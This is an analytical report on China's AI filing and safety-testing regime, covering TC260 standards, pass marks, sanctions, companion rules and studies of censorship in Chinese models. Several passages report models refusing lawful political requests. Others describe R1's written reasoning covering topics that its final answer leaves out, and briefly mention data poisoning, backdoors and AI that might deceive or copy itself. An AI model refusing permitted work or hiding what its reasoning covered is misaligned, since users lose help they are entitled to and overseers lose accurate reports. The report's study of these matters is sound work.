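| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | at most 5% refused |

The company runs all seven tests itself or hires an assessor. TC260 made this choice explicit in 2024. For an in-house assessment, the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for the legal part of the assessment all had to sign the report. The 2025 standard has no clause on signatures. The standard applies to providers, and the authorities and outside assessors can use it as a reference.

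Officials can repeat the last four tests because their accounts let them put questions to the unreleased model. The accounts do not let them see the training data, so for the first three tests they have to trust the company's records or ask for more material.

### What companies check in the training data

The assessment starts with the choice of data. Under the 2025 safety standard, a source can be a website's domain, a supplier or an open dataset. The company randomly samples each source before collecting data from it and again afterward. If more than 5% of a sample contains any of the first 29 risks (all except the two on reliability), the company may not use that source. A large foreign encyclopedia in which 1% of the articles broke the rules would pass this check, but the company would then have to find and remove those articles.

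The company next filters all the remaining data and tests what is left. In the human check, up to 160 of 4,000 items can be bad. The software check uses keywords and classification models, which are programs that sort content into categories. For a collection of one billion documents, the software would have to screen at least 100 million, and the company could pass with up to two million flagged. The standard does not explain why the pass mark is higher for the software check. One likely reason is that companies filter their data with the same kind of software, so a second pass should find little.

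The rules on foreign training data have loosened slightly. TC260 had banned companies from training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, even if the content was harmless. The 2025 text drops that ban but still requires companies to combine foreign data with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, which it does not define.

A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers training data in more detail and took effect on the same day. It uses the same 5%, 96% and 98% marks. Companies must record where their data came from, down to the web address. They must have at least two sources for each type of data, and each source must make up at least 1% of its type. "Source" presumably means a kind of source, such as websites, partner organizations or users. If every domain counted separately, each type of data could come from at most 100 domains, and no company could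 train a large model on the open web.

The companion standard also covers poisoned data, which an attacker plants in a training set to make the model worse or make it fail on particular inputs. The check for poisoned data is optional, as is a check that fine-tuning data agree with human values, but a company must filter out the 29 risks to meet the standard. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the draft standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), and noted that the draft's idea of safety included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

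A third standard covers the people who label and grade training examples. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a company must fine-tune its model on at least 200 examples for each risk, or 6,200 in all. Safety examples must also make up 3% of all labeled data, down from 30% in the draft.

### Keywords, questions and refusals

The keyword library is the simplest tool. A company updates it at least once a week and can use it to check training data, user inputs and model outputs. For models that run on a phone, the 2025 safety standard requires a local safety module that checks outputs with keywords or similar tools and updates its list when the phone goes online. Keyword filters catch forbidden names and phrases with little computing power, but they miss harmful answers phrased in ordinary words and may block harmless ones that contain a listed term.

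Assessors use a question bank to test the model directly. The company writes the questions, covers every language and type of content its service offers, and updates the bank at least once a month. Assessors draw questions at random, put them to the model, and check some answers by reading them and others with software. TC260 previously required separate samples for keywords and for classification models, but the 2025 text combines them into one software check.

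In the Wall Street Journal, Woo described the assessment as a 2,000-question ideological test and reported that specialized agencies now help AI companies pass it. That description is a little misleading, because 2,000 is the minimum size of the question bank, a company can pass by testing its model on half of those questions, and most of the required questions are not about ideology. Still, the agencies' existence suggests that companies find the process hard enough to pay for help.

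The 90% pass mark applies to what the model writes before any filter changes or blocks it, because a note in the 2025 safety standard defines model-generated content as direct, unprocessed output. Filters therefore can't raise the score, and users should see fewer bad answers than the score suggests. But the standard sets no pass mark for the complete service that the public uses, including its filters.

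A model that declined every question in the main question bank would get a perfect score, because a refusal contains none of the 31 risks. The two refusal tests, each with its own bank of questions, prevent this. The first bank holds questions that a model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The second holds questions that it should answer, on 13 subjects. Nine of these are about China, including its political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, and the other four are gender, age, occupation and health. A model fails if it refuses more than 15 of 300 questions from the second bank.

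The second bank limits how far a company can avoid trouble by having its chatbot refuse questions. Suppose the bank holds 500 questions, with the minimum of 20 on each of the nine Chinese subjects. A chatbot that refused all of those would decline about 108 of the 300 sampled questions and fail. One that refused only the questions about the political system would decline about 12 and could still pass. A company can therefore have its model refuse questions on a single subject, but not on China in general. Any answer the model does give must also be free of the 31 risks, which pushes companies toward approved answers on most of these subjects.

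All of the question tests have the same weakness because the standard does not require companies to keep the final test questions out of training. It recommends that they build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. A model trained on a question may answer it well and still fail on a new one about the same subject. Officials can avoid this problem by asking their own questions, but they do not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how much they differ from the companies' questions.

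### What 900 clean answers out of 1,000 mean

Suppose that a company draws 1,000 questions from its bank and human readers find 900 of the answers clean. The model has scored exactly 90% and passes. How well would it do on a very large number of similar questions? For a share *p* in a random sample of *n*, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points.

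The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 1.9 points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 88.1% and 91.9%. The model may really be slightly below the pass mark or slightly above it. (If only the company's own bank of 2,000 matters, the sample already covers half of it and the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points.)

Whether a model near the pass mark passes therefore depends on luck. A model with a true rate of 89% should fail, but it would pass the human check about one time in six. The standard does not limit how often a company may draw a new sample. With five independent attempts, the same model would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once.

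A clearly bad model has almost no chance of passing. If one answer in five breaks the rules, the model will score about 800 out of 1,000, give or take 25, and even many attempts would not get it to 900. A habit of repeating ethnic stereotypes or inventing scandals about real people will show up many times in a sample of this size, so the test is good at finding such faults.

Even if all 1,000 answers are clean, this doesn't show that the model never fails. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 questions is (1 − *f*)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 0.3%, so a perfect score rules out only failure rates above roughly one in 330, with 95% confidence. A model that fails once in 5,000 questions would get a perfect score about 82% of the time. To rule out that rate with the same confidence, the company would need about 15,000 clean answers in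 a row. If a service received a million such questions a day, that rate would mean about 200 bad answers daily.

These rates apply to questions like those in the bank, which companies write to provoke bad answers. Ordinary users mostly ask about homework or recipes, so they should get bad answers much less often. A determined attacker may get them far more often by rewording a request dozens of times or spreading it over a long conversation.

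The test also gives every failure the same weight, so an insulting remark about people from one province counts as much as accurate instructions for making a poison. If a company uses the smallest permitted bank, with the minimum number of questions on each risk, a sample of 1,000 will include about 70 on the rights of individuals. A model could fail all 70, including every question about harm to people's health, and still score 93%. The refusal test would not detect this, since its bank need not cover that group of risks. The refusal test does give more protection on politics. A model that answered every forbidden question on the three plainly political risks would fail, because it would refuse only about 88% of the refusal sample even if it refused every other question.

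A random sample with a 90% pass mark suits harms that are common and individually small. Testers need to search deliberately for rare but very serious failures, using expert questions and many attempts at the same goal. Even one successful attempt should count as a finding, however well the model does on the rest.

### Weapons, malware and deception

The 2024 document did mention such dangers in its general provisions, where TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also named the use of AI to write malicious software or create biological or chemical weapons. But none of these is among the 31 risks, and the document sets no test, minimum number of questions or pass mark for any of them, so a company could satisfy every numbered test without asking its model about weapons.

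The 2025 standard does not mention these dangers. AI Safety in China reported that the drafters had removed the passage from the draft national standard and did not restore it in the final version. The newsletter concluded that the standards focus on harms from models already in use. TC260 does discuss more extreme dangers in a separate document, its AI Safety Governance Framework.

A careful company could still test for some of them, for example by including questions about bomb-making under terrorism or about hacking under the category of other content prohibited by law. Even then, the refusal test would show only whether the model declines to help, not what it could do without its safeguards or with the right tools.

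The 2025 standard does not test whether a model could help to attack someone. The closest it comes is its rules on computer security, which could stop an outsider from sabotaging the model. Companies must regularly inspect a model for backdoors, audit their software for vulnerabilities, and watch for attacks hidden in users' messages. Backdoors are hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off. For these, assessors only check that the company has an inspection method and has kept records of using it.

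### How a recommended standard binds

The standard is only recommended, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. But AI Safety in China reported that companies treat it as a requirement in practice, because they have to submit their keyword libraries and test questions when they file. The introduction to the 2025 safety standard says that it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. The legal guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (Chambers, 2025) calls a generative AI security standard a key reference for companies seeking registration with the CAC. A company can use other methods, but it would then have to persuade the officials who decide on its filing to accept them.

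The details look even less binding on paper. The table of contents in the Chinese original marks both appendices as informative (资料性), meaning for reference only. One lists the 31 risks, and the other gives the sample sizes and most of the pass marks. Of the marks in the table above, only the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for answers appear in the main text. In the 2024 document, the list of risks was normative and all the pass marks were in the main text.

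The 2024 document was more flexible in other ways. TC260 allowed a company to use a different safety measure if it could prove that the measure worked as well. The question bank sizes were only recommendations, and missing a recommended item did not affect the overall result. That result could also be that the company had met the requirements "partially", and the document did not specify whether a model with this result could launch. Under the 2025 text, each item is either compliant or not, and there is no partial result.

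China has chosen a mandatory standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026, Xinhua reported that the national standards authority had approved a plan to draft the standard, under the CAC's supervision, for agents that serve the public. The standard will address leaked information, misused tools, agents that exceed their permissions and agents that depart from what the user intended. According to the report, the standard will give regulators a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing, which a recommended standard cannot provide.

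CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. This doubt is less serious for checks of a model's answers, which officials can do without much help from the company. The CAC accepted 133 model filings in September and October 2026. Seven people, each reading 500 answers a day, could read 1,000 answers from each model in about two months. Repeating the check after every important update would be much harder, and the standard leaves those later assessments to the companies.

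CSET's doubts are strongest about training data. The standard allows one bad answer in ten, but it is much stricter about personal information. Assessors sample at least 4,000 items from the full training data, and every item containing personal information must have the consent of the person concerned or another legal ground for its use. Training data taken from billions of web pages will include the names and opinions of millions of people who never consented. Few companies could honestly pass unless other legal grounds covered nearly all of this material. Officials have only test accounts, so they would not find out if a company had passed dishonestly.

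Many other items require only a document. To pass on accuracy, for example, a company has to show that it has technical measures to improve it, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. Such documents are easy to produce and hard to check from outside. In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security warned companies about the same problem, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. The bureau said the most common false signs of compliance are security equipment that nobody uses and rules that nobody carries out. It also said that filing is a condition for entering the market and does not prove that a service is safe.

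## What happens after launch, and to services that never filed?

A company's obligations continue after it receives a filing number. Zhu and Lü call filing and registration preconditions for running a product properly. They write that as long as the product is online, the company must keep out unlawful content, label what the product generates, protect personal information, handle complaints and security incidents, and display its filing or registration details. If the company closes the service, it has twenty working days to cancel the filing, according to Pi and colleagues.

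Providers must report any change to the information in their filing within ten working days. A new company name clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a retrained model does. That may be one reason the published lists record so few changes.

According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *China Law and Practice*, a provider must regularly verify the security of its models and data, as well as correct the model and report to the authorities when it finds illegal output. Under the Interim Measures, if someone uses a chatbot for illegal activities, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that person, keep records and tell the authorities. Providers must also give users an easy way to complain and must publish how long a reply will take.

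AI-generated content must carry a visible label for people and a hidden one in the file that other platforms can detect. Officials can easily check the visible label by opening an app, generating a picture and looking for it, which may explain why so many of the documented penalties concern labels. In November 2025 regulators summoned the operators of a batch of apps, ordered corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025).

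### Sanctions, from a summons to prosecution

The penalties come from several laws.

| Sanction | Main legal basis | Typical trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Summons to a meeting with regulators | Cybersecurity Law | A significant security risk |
| Warning, public criticism or order to correct | Interim Measures, Article 21 | A violation for which no other law sets a penalty |
| Fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms | A grave failure to file an algorithm |
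| Suspension of the service | Interim Measures, Article 21 | A serious violation, or a refusal to correct one |
| Removal from app stores | Deep synthesis rules, Article 13 | A missing assessment or filing, or another breach |
| Fine of up to 10 million yuan, or closure of the website or app | Amended Cybersecurity Law, Article 69 | Failure to remove prohibited content, with especially severe consequences |
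| Prosecution | Criminal Law | A crime, such as producing pornography for profit |

The fine for failing to file is small, at most a tenth of what Shenzhen may pay a company for completing an algorithm filing. A company with many users would lose much more if officials took its service offline. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *China Trends and Developments* that the CAC may take down unfiled services in enforcement sweeps, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content.

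In most documented cases, regulators start with the mildest measures. In March 2026 the internet regulator in Wuxi, Jiangsu province, summoned a company that had not registered its AI application or done the required safety evaluation. MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026) presents the case as a sign of tighter oversight.

A month later the CAC announced penalties against three better-known apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, for failing to label AI-generated content properly. It acted under the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labeling rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026). The penalties included summonses, orders to correct and warnings. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026)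 reported that regulators also penalized the individuals responsible.

In the harshest known case, prosecutors charged the founder of Alien Chat, an AI chat service, over pornographic content that the AI had generated. Yin and colleagues mention the case in their warning about unfiled services, but the charge they describe concerns the content rather than a failure to file. The January 2026 AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree lists an appeal hearing in China's first criminal conviction of an AI service provider over pornography, which is probably the same case.

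### App stores as checkpoints

The CAC's staff cannot inspect every new app, so the deep synthesis rules assign part of the work to app stores. Some stores have removed apps that broke the rules and now ask for an algorithm filing number before listing a new app, according to Pi and colleagues. In 2026 Huawei's store added a dedicated check of generative AI filings and labels. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also retest samples of apps already in their stores, according to the CAC's September 2026 report on its enforcement campaign.

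The CAC also supervises the app stores. In 2023 it published its first list of stores that had filed their business details, with 26 entries that included stores run by Tencent, Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung. Apple's App Store was not on the list, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Enforces New Filing Rules on Smartphone App Stores*.

An app store that asks only for an algorithm filing number learns little about a product's safety, because officials issue that number once the paperwork is complete. Huawei's newer check is stricter if it covers model filing, as its description suggests. But many AI products are not distributed through phone app stores. A chatbot can run on a website, as a "mini-program" inside another app, or as one of thousands of agents on a platform where users build their own.

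### The 2026 campaign

On April 30, 2026, the CAC announced a four-month national campaign against the misuse of AI. The first of its two phases dealt with AI services, and the second mainly with harmful content that people make with them. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) led with disinformation, minors and "digital swill", and mentioned the registration of large models further down.

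The CAC's own notice put missing filings first. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, the first phase had seven targets:

- failure to file or register a model or application as required
- weak security and content filtering
- unsafe or unlawfully obtained training data
- data poisoning, including attempts to plant marketing in chatbots' answers
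- missing or faulty labels
- use of AI for illegal activities such as hacking and impersonation
- poor security management of open-source models

According to the CAC's first-phase results, published on July 6, 2026, officials and platforms had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They had also removed over 6 million pieces of unlawful content, acted against 26,000 accounts, and taken down 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets.

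The CAC did not break down the 14,000 products by violation, so it is unclear how many lacked a required filing. The figure includes an unknown number of products with bad labels or weak filters, some of which may have had a filing. "Dealt with" (处置) could mean anything from a correction to a closure. By the end of June, the authorities had accepted 1,586 model filings and registrations in total. If one in ten of the products had lacked a required filing, there would have been about 1,400 unfiled services, nearly as many as the accepted filings and registrations.

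Agents also make the count harder to interpret. In a similar campaign in 2025, the authorities dealt with more than 3,500 products between April and June 20, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). About a week earlier, Shanghai had reported taking down about 2,700 agents in its part of the campaign, which also targeted unregistered services, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). If both totals count products the same way, Shanghai's agents made up about three quarters of the national figure. An agent can be a character that one user set up on somebody else's platform, so thousands of "products" may involve only a few companies. The rise from 3,500 to 14,000 is therefore weak evidence that more companies were skipping the filing.

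Besides counting violations, Zhejiang's office had companies improve how their models judge meaning and had them run frequent regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether a change has broken something. Jiangsu opened a special channel for public reports. These measures partly make up for the lack of routine official testing after launch.

The second phase was mostly about content. By September 2 the authorities had removed 5.61 million more items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. One group of published cases involved platforms whose agents produced pornography or other material harmful to minors. The CAC said operators who refused to make corrections faced warnings, fines, removal or closure, but it again did not report how many received each penalty.

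### Foreign models without a filing

Foreign models are not exempt from filing. If a foreign company offers an unfiled service from abroad, Chinese officials can't easily fine it, but they can have the service blocked.

Relying on foreign technology also makes a filing harder to obtain. According to Yin and colleagues, Chinese regulators see dependence on foreign online services or overseas infrastructure as a weak point. Such services are outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack a required Chinese security certification, controls on sensitive content and mechanisms to promote "positive energy", the official term for uplifting content that suits the Party. The CAC therefore tends to review products that depend on them with more caution. Some of these concerns are about cybersecurity, but a foreign developer would also have to build political content control into its product.

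Foreign brands can still get their services filed. Samsung's Galaxy AI and Apple Intelligence were both on a list of seven filed phone services in July 2026. On the day the list appeared, news broke that several flagship Samsung phones would use small models from ModelBest, a Beijing company, according to Merits & Tree's July bulletin. Apple also has Chinese partners. These examples suggest that a foreign company's best route is to put its brand on a service that runs at least partly on Chinese models.

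Open-weight models are harder to keep out because a developer can download one and run it without the original company's help. Under the campaign, open-source platforms were told to check who uploads models and to deal with dangerous ones, but the first-phase results mention the removal of datasets and not of models.

### The rules on AI companions

On April 10, 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued compulsory rules on AI companions, mainly to protect users. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, the rules apply to services for the public that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and offer continuous emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions, emotional care and virtual relationships as examples.

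The harms differ from those in the main filing system. Providers must not deliberately blur the line between human and machine, or design a product to replace real relationships, control users psychologically or make them dependent. They must not exploit a user's age or illness to encourage unreasonable spending. They also can't escape liability by blaming the machine's "autonomous behavior", according to Merits & Tree.

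Yin and colleagues give one million registered users as the threshold for a CAC security assessment, though they may have taken the figure from the draft. A threshold based on users makes sense for a regulator with limited staff, but many people may become attached to a companion before this assessment takes place. The ordinary filing or registration is supposed to cover the launch, but its tests were not designed to detect emotional dependence.

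The final rules are softer than the December 2025 draft in several places but stricter on minors. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the two versions.

| Matter | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally | Only continuous emotional interaction; tutoring bots and productivity assistants are exempt |
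| A user at high risk, for example of suicide | A person must take over the conversation | The provider takes "necessary intervention measures" and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Protection mode for minors | One mode | Several modes for different ages |
| Parental consent | No specific rule for under-14s | Specifically required for users under 14 |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | No complete ban | Banned |

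The newsletter describes the original scope as all "human-like" AI, which is slightly too broad, because the draft already required emotional interaction. The main changes to the scope were the addition of the word "continuous" and the exemptions. The change for users in danger matters more. The agencies dropped the demand that staff take over these conversations, which few companies could have met, because a company with millions of users would need a large staff on call. But a provider can now respond to a suicidal user with automated messages and a call to an emergency contact, which may be too little if nobody answers.

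Services can enforce the ban on virtual partners for minors only if they know which users are minors. A teenager who uses a parent's account may bypass every age-based mode.

Chinese scholars have also found gaps in the rules. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the rules define some key concepts poorly and use too simple a test for vulnerable users. They propose considering users' mental state and adding an early risk assessment, which would help severely depressed adults whom age-based rules would miss.

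### How strong is the gate?

The April campaign came 32 months after the Interim Measures took effect, and the CAC still put missing filings at the top of its list. So enough services had reached the public without the required procedure to justify national action. Nothing technical prevents a company from putting an unfiled chatbot on a website, so the requirement works only if a store, a platform, an inspector or a member of the public notices that the filing is missing.

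Large companies have good reasons to comply. They need app stores, they are easy to find, and a takedown would hurt them far more than filing would. A small developer chooses between a procedure with no fixed end date and a modest risk of a summons. Some probably don't know that they have to file, since Zhu and Lü describe firms that rely on their model supplier's filing.

How much these gaps matter depends on the harm. Officials who want to control what most people read can concentrate on the services with the largest audiences, since an unfiled chatbot with few users has little effect on that aim. The gaps are more serious for user protection, because officials may never inspect an unfiled companion app with 500 users, even if one of those users is a suicidal 13-year-old.

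## How far does the regime shape what Chinese models say about politics?

Chinese models refuse political questions much more often than American ones, and many of their answers follow the official line. Several research groups measured this in 2025 and 2026. It is harder to tell how much of this the filing system causes, because China was censoring political speech long before chatbots existed.

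### Refusals, errors and approved answers

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four were Chinese: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all tested in 2023, and a DeepSeek model tested in 2025. The other five were American, from OpenAI and Meta. The questions covered events that censors had suppressed on Chinese social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. Most models got every question in 100 separate conversations, in both Chinese and English.

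When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. The gap in accuracy was smaller. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' responses failed to give the key facts, with DeepSeek doing worst, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

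Three of these Chinese models are now very old, and Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023. They also queried the models through programming interfaces, so their figures leave out some of what app users experience. For example, they found that Ernie Bot erased the whole conversation in response to certain questions.

More recent tests suggest that refusals now show only part of the regime's influence. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions in five languages to about two dozen current models for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions, though not always. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes". Ozerov scored answers from least to most "pro-China", partly from a Western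 liberal-democratic perspective, so a Chinese official would score some of them differently.

Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports similar results from a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics by the German company Aleph Alpha. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

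A general comparison of this kind can't show whether a model avoids Chinese politics in particular or is simply cautious. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the place names and the name of the government in otherwise identical requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as a petition. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the English requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28% of those set in an invented place. Four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others.

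The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organize people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even when the request was to mobilize people in support of the government, they refused 54% of the time. This closely matches Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which applies to services with "the capacity for social mobilization", whatever the mobilization is for.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and abroad shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. The models were also much more evasive, which a test that counts only refusals would miss. They redirected users to official channels or gave heavily qualified help in 23% of their political answers, up from 2% in English.

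The same study did not establish that the Chinese models' extra refusals are concentrated in politics. The researchers compared harmful political requests with nonpolitical ones of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests, but that difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models. This doesn't contradict Pan and Xu, because they asked for information, while the political requests in this part of the study asked for help with things like military coups and election manipulation, which some American models often refuse too.

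### Three places where control can enter

A developer first trains a model on a large collection of text. If censors have deleted accounts of a protest and state media have published their own in their place, the model learns the state media's version. Later training, such as fine-tuning, can teach it to refuse a question or give an approved answer. Finally, filters around the hosted service can block the user's question, the search results or the model's answer.

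Outsiders don't have the unfiltered accounts that officials use, but they can compare the official app with a downloaded copy of the same model. If only the app blocks a question, a filter is blocking it. If both refuse, the control is in the model's weights. It could have come from the original training text or from later training, and this comparison doesn't show which. To find out, researchers need two models that share their original training but differ in their later training, or foreign models trained on the same Chinese text.

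**Filters.** Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues recorded the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chatbots in March 2025 (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They asked 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. The table gives the share of questions that each service blocked at least once.

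| Service | English | Simplified Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% |

The researchers and three experts on Chinese censorship picked questions that were likely to trigger blocks, so block rates in ordinary use must be far lower. A service with a low block rate can still be controlled in other ways. Doubao's filters rarely blocked anything, but its model was one of the four that refused most requests about political activity in China.

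The recordings also show filters overriding the model. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the service replaced the answer with a content security warning. Blocks on the question itself were very consistent in most services, but blocks on the answer were less so. Of the 349 questions whose answers were blocked at least once, only 29 had them blocked all five times. Such filters are still in use. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (November 2026) describes asking nine models, four of them Chinese, about feminism in China, and twice seeing text appear on the screen and then vanish.

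**Later training.** Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek's R1 censored and that three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 normally reasons in writing before it answers. On these questions it skipped the reasoning and, 97% of the time, gave a stock statement praising China. It did this even when run privately, outside DeepSeek's service, so the service's filters can't explain those refusals.

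DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models share the same original training, but V3 censored only 13% of the same questions. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose questions that R1 had failed, so the results don't show how often R1 censors political questions in general. Still, a gap this large suggests that the difference comes from later training. Smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers censored at most 0.3% of the questions, so censorship doesn't automatically pass from one model to another trained on its answers.

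Developers can also train a model to censor with only a few examples. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. The censorship also spread to sensitive topics that the added examples did not cover, which may help explain why real models sometimes refuse harmless questions. For example, Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek would not give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

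R1's answers also seem to omit material that appears in its reasoning. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese censors had removed. DeepSeek's programming interface blocked the request or returned nothing for 12 of them. For another 72, about 11%, the model's written reasoning dealt with the topic, but the final answer contained none of the topic's key terms. None of 20 unrelated control topics had either problem. The method counts words, so it misses any answer that names the topic and then gives the official version. Because the test ran through DeepSeek's own service, it can't fully separate the effects of later training from those of filtering.

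Political controls trained into a model's weights remain wherever the model is used. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) tested GLM, a Chinese model that the French company Mistral also offers to its customers. GLM gave propaganda or refused to answer in 64% of cases in Chinese and 47% in English.

In the same test, Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers when asked in Chinese. It never did so in French or English, though the test included only ten answers in those languages. Mistral isn't a Chinese company and doesn't train its models to satisfy the CAC, so the denials most likely come from Chinese text in its training data, perhaps including text written by other models.

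Other research supports this explanation. Fortune (2026) reported on a *Nature* paper about how China's state-controlled media influences training data, including a large public collection of web text. According to Ozerov, the paper found that models tend to be more favorable to a country with little press freedom when asked in that country's language. Ozerov's own tests found the same pattern in most American and Chinese models, with a much larger difference in the Chinese ones. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censored source text in every model it evaluated.

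Some smaller tests reached different conclusions about language. *Controlling information in the age of AI* used more than 100 prompts on DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen and got almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* found Qwen closer to the official line in English than in Chinese, though on a single question. Ozerov's result deserves more weight because it draws on far more questions and models, but these exceptions suggest that source text isn't the only influence on the models' answers.

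### Does the filing cause it?

A Chinese chatbot's refusal to discuss Tiananmen could have any of several causes. Its developer may have trained it to avoid the subject in order to pass the filing. But the model may also have learned to do so from censored text, or the company may be cautious for its own reasons or following content rules that applied to websites long before 2023.

Censored source text can explain much of the tone of the answers but few of the refusals. American models also learn from Chinese text, and they hardly ever refused Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. Refusal rates also differed much less between a model's Chinese and English answers than between Chinese and American models. A model with gaps in its knowledge should also struggle to recognize what is sensitive. But when Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify political requests instead of carrying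 them out, three completed the task, and they correctly classified 95% of the requests for plain criticism as not mobilizing anyone, though they had refused 42% of such requests.

General caution doesn't fit the evidence either, since the same models helped with most of the same requests when the setting was abroad. Pan and Xu also found much smaller differences between Chinese and American models on 30 less sensitive questions. Caution specifically about Chinese politics may fit, but it is hard to treat as a cause separate from the law. The Interim Measures make providers responsible for generated content as if they had produced it themselves. Excessive caution is a predictable result, because a company risks losing its service if it blocks too little but only risks annoying some users if it blocks too much.

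Older platform rules are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. They reflect the same concern with social mobilization, and Chinese internet companies had used keyword filters for years before they built chatbots. The available before-and-after comparison is only weak evidence that the new rules mattered. Pan and Xu used a version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused 10% of the questions, compared with 32% to 60% for the later Chinese models. The comparison includes only one earlier model, and its academic origins might explain the difference. Even 10% was well above the American rate, which suggests that some control was in place before the Measures.

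There is more direct evidence that officials pay attention to political answers. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment report that specialized CAC teams audited Chinese models with "a strong focus on ensuring high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. They also quote the CAC's own account of its 2025 campaign against AI misuse. The CAC took credit for BaiChuan's decision to stop using questionable sources of training data, and for improvements to the systems 360 and DeepInsight Technology use to block politically sensitive and pornographic content. Official review also affected later training, according to the lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise in 2024. They said companies went through several rounds of fine-tuning before officials accepted a model.

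Chinese evaluators have even treated the reasoning a model produces before its answer as a problem. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, and the company Ant Group jointly tested R1 and found sensitive categories in 6% of its reasoning processes, which they called a new type of content security risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The test was not part of a filing, but it suggests that some evaluators may object to a model's reasoning even when its final answer is acceptable.

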